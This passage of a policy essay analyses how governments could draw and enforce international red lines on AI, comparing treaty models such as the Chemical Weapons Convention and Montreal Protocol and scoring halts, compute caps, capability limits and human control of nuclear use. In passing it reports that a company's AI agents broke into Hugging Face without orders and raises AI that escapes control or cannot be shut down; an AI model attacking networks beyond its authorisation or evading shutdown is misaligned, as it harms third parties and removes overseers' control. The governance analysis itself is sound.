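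There are also too many candidate lines. In the spinner sessions of the hawk-dove experiment, all the players watched the same spinner. If two spinners had pointed to different outcomes, each player could have followed the one more favourable to them, and both would have insisted. McAdams and Nadler accept that a law may fail to become focal if it is unclear or little known, or if an older custom favours a different outcome. People who follow AI policy hear about compute caps, freezes and bans on superintelligence, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines demands limits without naming them.

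The hardest part to reproduce is the long period before the limit restricts anyone's work. Embryologists had some 32 years between Warnock's report and the first experiments that came near the limit. The American reporting threshold of October 2023, set at 10²⁶ FLOP, applied to no known model at the time, but 16 months later xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimated had taken more than that to train. If the computing used for the largest models keeps growing tenfold every 20 months, they will reach a cap set at ten times the present maximum in 20 months. A higher cap would take longer to reach, but it might permit a dangerous model.

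Governments could still agree to some other lines without giving up much. Companies say that people continue to direct their AI research, so a government would lose little today by promising to rule out AI development that involves no humans. Once companies have automated researchers, the same promise would probably mean giving up more. The promise would not settle how much humans must do, but governments that made it now would have a common starting point for arguing about that later.

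### Whether a crisis would help

Governments may not act until something goes badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding limits nearly impossible at present. A crisis could briefly change that by making inaction look worse than cooperation. They therefore want governments to agree on red lines and draft treaties beforehand, so that nobody has to start from nothing in an emergency. They describe this as second best to acting before any disaster.

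Wilkinson and colleagues' historical examples support preparation somewhat better than they support waiting. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions within five months, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other. They could work from guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published. But these conventions required governments to share information and did not limit what reactors they could build. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which restricts a group of gases used in refrigeration and air conditioning. The United States and others had a draft ready years before enough governments would accept it. That draft saved time, but no sudden disaster produced the agreement.

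The paper acknowledges that crises can fail to produce lasting cooperation. Covid-19 killed millions of people and led to little of it, partly because governments disagreed about where the virus came from and could blame one another. According to the paper, a crisis is most likely to produce good rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, and competent institutions already exist. An AI disaster might meet none of these conditions. If a Chinese power grid failed after an attack by an American company's AI agents, the Chinese government might suspect the American government, which might not know what had happened.

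The attack on Hugging Face in July was a small version of such an event. Within about ten weeks Washington and Beijing announced their channel for reporting AI incidents, though it is hard to know how much the attack contributed. An American company's agents attacked another American company, so China suffered no comparable harm. As after Chernobyl, governments found it easier to agree on sharing information than on forbidding anything.

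A more serious objection is that a crisis can draw everyone's attention to the wrong line. Fear of fallout helped produce the test ban of 1963, which did not ban underground testing. After British police uncovered a plot in 2006 to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, airports around the world began limiting passengers to containers of 100 millilitres, a rule that addressed the method those plotters had chosen. Many airports still applied that limit almost two decades later.

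If the first AI disaster is a cyberattack, governments may rush to ban autonomous hacking and leave recursive self-improvement unregulated. If a terrorist uses a small open-weight model to make a pathogen, a cap on the largest training runs will look irrelevant, even if the next danger comes from a very large model. Once a hurried rule is in force, officials will copy it and companies will build their procedures around it, so it will benefit from precedent as much as a good rule would.

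Agreeing on red lines in advance partly addresses this, because officials who already have a list covering several dangers are less likely to think only of the latest one. But the rivalry that prevents a treaty also makes it hard to agree on the list. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments could settle the wording first and decide later whether to be bound by it. A government gives up little by discussing a draft, and its negotiators learn which limits the other side recognises. The plan still depends on a crisis that is bad enough to change minds but leaves time to act. If the first serious accident is a model that nobody can shut down, even a treaty drafted in advance will come too late.

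## Designing a treaty around a line

A treaty that governments draft years before they need it will have to deal with AI systems that didn't exist when it was written, so the drafters must decide how much to settle in the text and how much to leave for later.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle in advance what people may do, and standards, which leave the details until a case arises. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on dangerous driving is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that a rule usually takes more work to write, because somebody has to decide the right answer beforehand, while a standard takes more work to use, because people and courts have to work out the answer each time.

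Suppose experts need 100 days to write a rule for training runs and half a day to apply it to each run, while a standard takes 10 days to write and five days to apply to each run. The rule takes less total time once it covers more than 20 runs. If AI changes so fast that experts must rewrite the rule every two years, it has to cover more than about 20 runs in each two-year period to save time. On these figures, a rule suits thousands of small runs, and officials could examine a few larger ones individually. The MIRI draft works somewhat like this. It leaves small runs alone, but American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve each larger run that falls below the threshold for its ban.

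Within a country, a court can settle what a standard means. The United States and China have no court that both would obey on AI, so under a standard such as "no dangerous AI", each would judge the other's models for itself. Both would make those judgments already knowing whose company stood to lose.

Precise rules leave gaps. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that released poison gas, but not other ways of releasing it. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters instead (Lamberth and Scharre, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A treaty on a changing technology therefore usually needs both precise rules that inspectors can apply and a broad standard that covers evasions.

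### A ban with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines the two. Article I, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, commits parties "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep chemical weapons. The convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

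Inspectors could not check every toxic chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, and a factory that makes more than 30 tonnes of one a year must declare it. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because cities need it to clean their water. Syria's chlorine attacks still broke the convention, because it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is listed.

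The parties can change the lists much more easily than the ban. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a change to a list, the change passes unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, a conference of all the parties decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. An amendment to the ban needs votes in favour from a majority of all the parties and none against, and every party that voted for it must then ratify it.

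Even the easier procedure takes about a year if nobody objects. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the lists. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding agents of this kind, and the change took effect about 20 months later. Until then, factories did not have to declare such chemicals, although using them to kill people was already illegal.

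An AI treaty could not copy the convention's test of purpose unchanged, because a developer with good intentions could still build a system that escapes control. Scher and colleagues see the same problem in the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which covers only lasers designed to blind people. Their draft forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, whatever the developer intends. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a government would not have to prove intent.

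### Limits that the parties can tighten

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 sets limits on listed substances and lets its parties tighten them without a new treaty. It originally required developed countries to cut their use of CFCs to half the 1986 level from July 1998. In 1990 the parties brought this cut forward to 1995 and agreed to end CFC use by 2000. In 1992 they lowered the limit to 25% of the 1986 level from January 1994 and moved the end date to 1996.

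The parties call these changes adjustments. A government must circulate its proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, and the result binds every party, including those that voted against it. Originally, the majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the substances. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, replaced that condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for compliance. China and India, which had stayed out in 1987, then joined.

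The parties to the Montreal Protocol can't use an adjustment to add a new group of substances. When manufacturers replaced CFCs, many turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. To limit HFCs, governments needed a full amendment, the Kigali Amendment, which they adopted only in 2016 and which binds only countries that ratify it. A treaty that limits computing power could have the same problem if developers switched from larger training runs to methods the treaty did not list.

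The table sketches what each model would look like for AI.

| Part of the treaty | On the chemical weapons model | On the Montreal model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated category | No AI that could escape human control or help kill large numbers of people | No development of superintelligence |
| Measurable proxy | Lists of systems and activities that developers may not build, may build with a licence, or must declare | Caps on training compute and on chips per site, with dates for each cut |
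| Body that moves the proxy | Technical staff and a council propose changes, which pass unless a party objects or, after an objection, if two-thirds agree | The parties vote, with separate majorities for leaders and laggards |
| Main weakness | Governments must agree that an unlisted system belongs to the category | New ways of making AI dangerous wait for an amendment |

A list of forbidden methods always lags behind new inventions. The MIRI draft instead lists approved techniques, so a new method for larger training runs stays illegal until somebody approves it. This would close gaps sooner but also delay harmless research.

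The United States and China would probably not agree to let other countries outvote them. If votes depended on computing power, as votes under the Montreal Protocol originally depended on CFC consumption, the United States could block every change and China might be unable to block any. The MIRI draft gives both countries a veto. The head of its technical body may change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

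Such a body would not be purely technical either. Daley (2026) makes this point in *Proving the Negative* about the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Similarly, AI experts could not settle how much doubt to accept under a compute cap.

### Moving a line without losing it

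Governments can keep moving a line to follow the technology, but it may then stop being the one that everyone expects. A fixed number can remain useful even after the treaty that set it expires. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each, expired in February 2026. Nine months later, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggested that China, Russia and the United States could voluntarily observe the same limit. This would constrain China little, since it is unlikely to pass 700 soon. By contrast, American officials raised their limit on computer exports five times in 30 months, so nobody had much reason to treat any of those figures as permanent.

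Governments can partly avoid this by setting the date of each review in the treaty, so that everyone expects it. A government that wants a lower cap then does not have to call a special meeting, which its rival might take as an accusation. The Montreal Protocol requires a review at least every four years. That would be too slow for AI if the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold each year, since it would fall 81-fold in four years.

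A treaty can also fix the cuts themselves, either by date or by formula. With dates, both governments know next year's limit without measuring anything, but the schedule may turn out to be wrong. A formula that lowers the cap as algorithms improve would follow actual progress more closely, but governments could argue about how much algorithms had improved. They could combine the two by setting dates and letting a technical body speed up or delay each cut within limits.

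When governments disagree about a cut, the treaty's default determines whether it happens. Suppose that a cut is necessary, and that each of two governments independently has a 70% chance of supporting it. If both must approve, the cut goes ahead 49% of the time. If it goes ahead unless both vote to cancel it, that rises to 91%. The Montreal Protocol's original cut to 50% followed the second rule, applying automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted otherwise. The MIRI draft's emergency procedure has the opposite default, so a government that dislikes a cut only has to wait 30 days. Governments are less willing to accept automatic cuts, though, because they know when they sign that they may be unable to stop one.

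Some treaties make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it. If the cap can only fall, companies gain nothing by lobbying to raise it, and each government can expect the other to plan for lower levels. But then governments can't correct a cap that turns out to be too strict, and if they foresee this, they will insist on a high one at the start. They could instead let the technical body lower the cap and require a full amendment to raise it. By contrast, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set limits on enrichment and stockpiles that were due to end after 15 years, and critics objected that Iran only had to wait for them to expire.

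### Conditions for success

Lamberth and Scharre looked at why some arms control agreements last and others collapse. Governments rarely give up very useful weapons, however horrible, which is why chemical weapons have been easier to ban than nuclear ones. An agreement also needs clear limits that governments can obey and check, and it works better if few countries have to take part. Fear that others will retaliate seems to matter much more than whether the agreement is legally binding.

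A line can be hard for governments to obey if they might cross it by accident. Britain and Germany initially held back from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, lost German bombers hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides soon abandoned their restraint. A line on what AI agents do could fail in the same way, because a company's agents might attack a foreign network without orders, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. A limit on training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP would be harder to cross by accident, because nobody starts a run that large by mistake.

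Because an army can change a weapon's software after inspectors leave, Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting things that other states can see. Governments worried about swarms of autonomous drones, for example, might ban all small armed drones. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. A line drawn this way is easier to check, but it also restricts weapons that don't pose the danger the treaty is meant to address.

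The United States and China lead in AI, so they could start a treaty alone, but they would soon need other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Legal scholars have mostly argued for action. In September 2026, Koh and Walton called for urgent international work on regulating AI after company leaders' warnings (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*). Two months later, Martin and Kelly argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China (*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, 2026). On the stag-hunt figures from Carlsmith's model, this is true only if each government takes the danger seriously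 and expects the other to hold back. In a second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models. This second argument matters more for the stag hunt, because auditing could give each government a reason to expect restraint from the other.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They stress how much AI could add to a state's power. By Lamberth and Scharre's reasoning, that potential power is also why states would resist limits on AI.

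### Joining a treaty and obeying it

A heavier penalty for cheating makes members more likely to obey, but it can also keep honest developers from joining if they fear that inspectors will punish them by mistake. A simple model published online in 2026 separates the two decisions. A developer that joins and obeys gets the value of membership, *V*, minus the cost of compliance, *C*. A cheat avoids *C* and makes an extra gain, *G*, but pays *H* to hide the violation. The penalty is *F*. Cheats suffer it with probability *p* and honest members with probability *q*, and staying outside is worth nothing. Obeying is better than cheating if

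(*p* − *q*)*F* > *G* + *C* − *H*,

and joining is better than staying out if

*V* − *C* − *qF* > 0.

In the model's example, *V* is 0.48, *C* is 0.20, *G* is 0.35, *H* is 0.10, *p* is 50% and *q* is 6%. Any penalty between about 1.0 and 4.7 then satisfies both conditions. If the line were so vague that inspectors caught only 40% of cheats and wrongly punished 20% of honest members, the penalty would have to be above 2.25 to stop cheating and below 1.4 to keep honest developers in the treaty, so no penalty would work.

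In the model, membership becomes more valuable as the treaty covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity. With a penalty of 1.46, an honest developer should join only if coverage exceeds 36%, so a treaty without the United States would probably fall short. The figures are invented, and a government's position under a treaty differs from a developer's because a rival government can retaliate but cannot impose a fine. Still, the example gives a practical reason to value precision, since inspectors who can tell violations from lawful work can deter cheating without scaring away honest members.

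### Comparing four lines

The tests below cover whether governments would expect each other to recognise a line, whether two honest inspectors would agree on where it runs, and whether other states could see a violation. They also cover whether the line blocks the main routes to dangerous AI, whether both leaders and laggards could accept it, and whether it would keep working as the technology changes. Scores are rough judgments from 0 (fails) to 3 (strong). The compute limit is a cap on each training run, and the human-control rule is the promise the United States and China have already made about nuclear weapons.

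| Test | Halt | Compute limit | Capability limit | Human control of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | 3: zero has no close rival | 1: several powers of ten compete | 2: people know the dangers, but proposed lists differ | 3: both governments have affirmed it |
| Precise | 1: somebody must define "more capable" | 3: inspectors can count by an agreed method | 1: verdicts depend on tests and pass marks | 2: clear except for orders given in advance |
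| Visible | 1: large runs show, research does not | 2: data centres show, their work does not | 1: outsiders can test only released models | 0: no rival may inspect command systems |
| Complete | 3: it covers training and research | 1: it misses distillation and better algorithms | 2: any route counts, but untested dangers escape | 0: AI development continues |
| Acceptable | 0: leaders lose growth, laggards lose the chance to catch up | 1: laggards can reach the cap, leaders cannot pass it | 2: most commercial AI stays legal | 3: neither side gives up much |
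| Durable | 2: the aim stays fixed, but hiding gets easier | 1: it needs repeated cuts | 2: the limit stays put, but tests wear out | 2: the wording lasts, but faster weapons favour automation |

Some of these scores are open to dispute. Daley calls the monitoring of computing power only "moderately transparent", and the AI Frontiers article *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that, unlike enriched uranium, computations leave no physical traces. The human-control rule gets full marks for recognition partly because governments keep repeating it. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the Chinese account of the September summit again said that AI must stay under human control. The tests also affect one another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes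 that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it, so a line that nobody can check may also be less acceptable.

The halt, the capability limit and human control each total 10 and the compute limit totals 9, which is too small a difference to choose between them. A government with a particular aim would care more about some tests than others, so the next table adds the scores on the two tests that matter most for each aim and excludes any line that scores 0 on either.

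| Aim | Tests | Ranking | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on something soon | Recognisable, acceptable | Human control 6, capability limit 4, compute limit 2 | Halt |
| Catch violations | Precise, visible | Compute limit 5, halt and capability limit 2 each | Human control |
| Prevent superintelligence for decades | Complete, durable | Halt 5, capability limit 4, compute limit 2 | Human control |

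If the aim were to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war, human control would score much higher on completeness. A halt would score lower, because armies could still misuse the AI they already have. Extending human control to drones might lower its acceptability from 3 to 1, given the opposition to binding rules in Geneva. Human control would then only tie with a capability limit as the easiest line to agree on soon.

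Governments could also combine a capability limit with a compute limit. The treaty would name dangerous abilities as the banned category and use a compute cap as the proxy. If the combination gets the better of the two scores on every test except acceptability, where it gets the worse one, its total is 12. That total is somewhat generous, because a developer could reach a forbidden ability with a training run below the cap, and inspectors might never find out.
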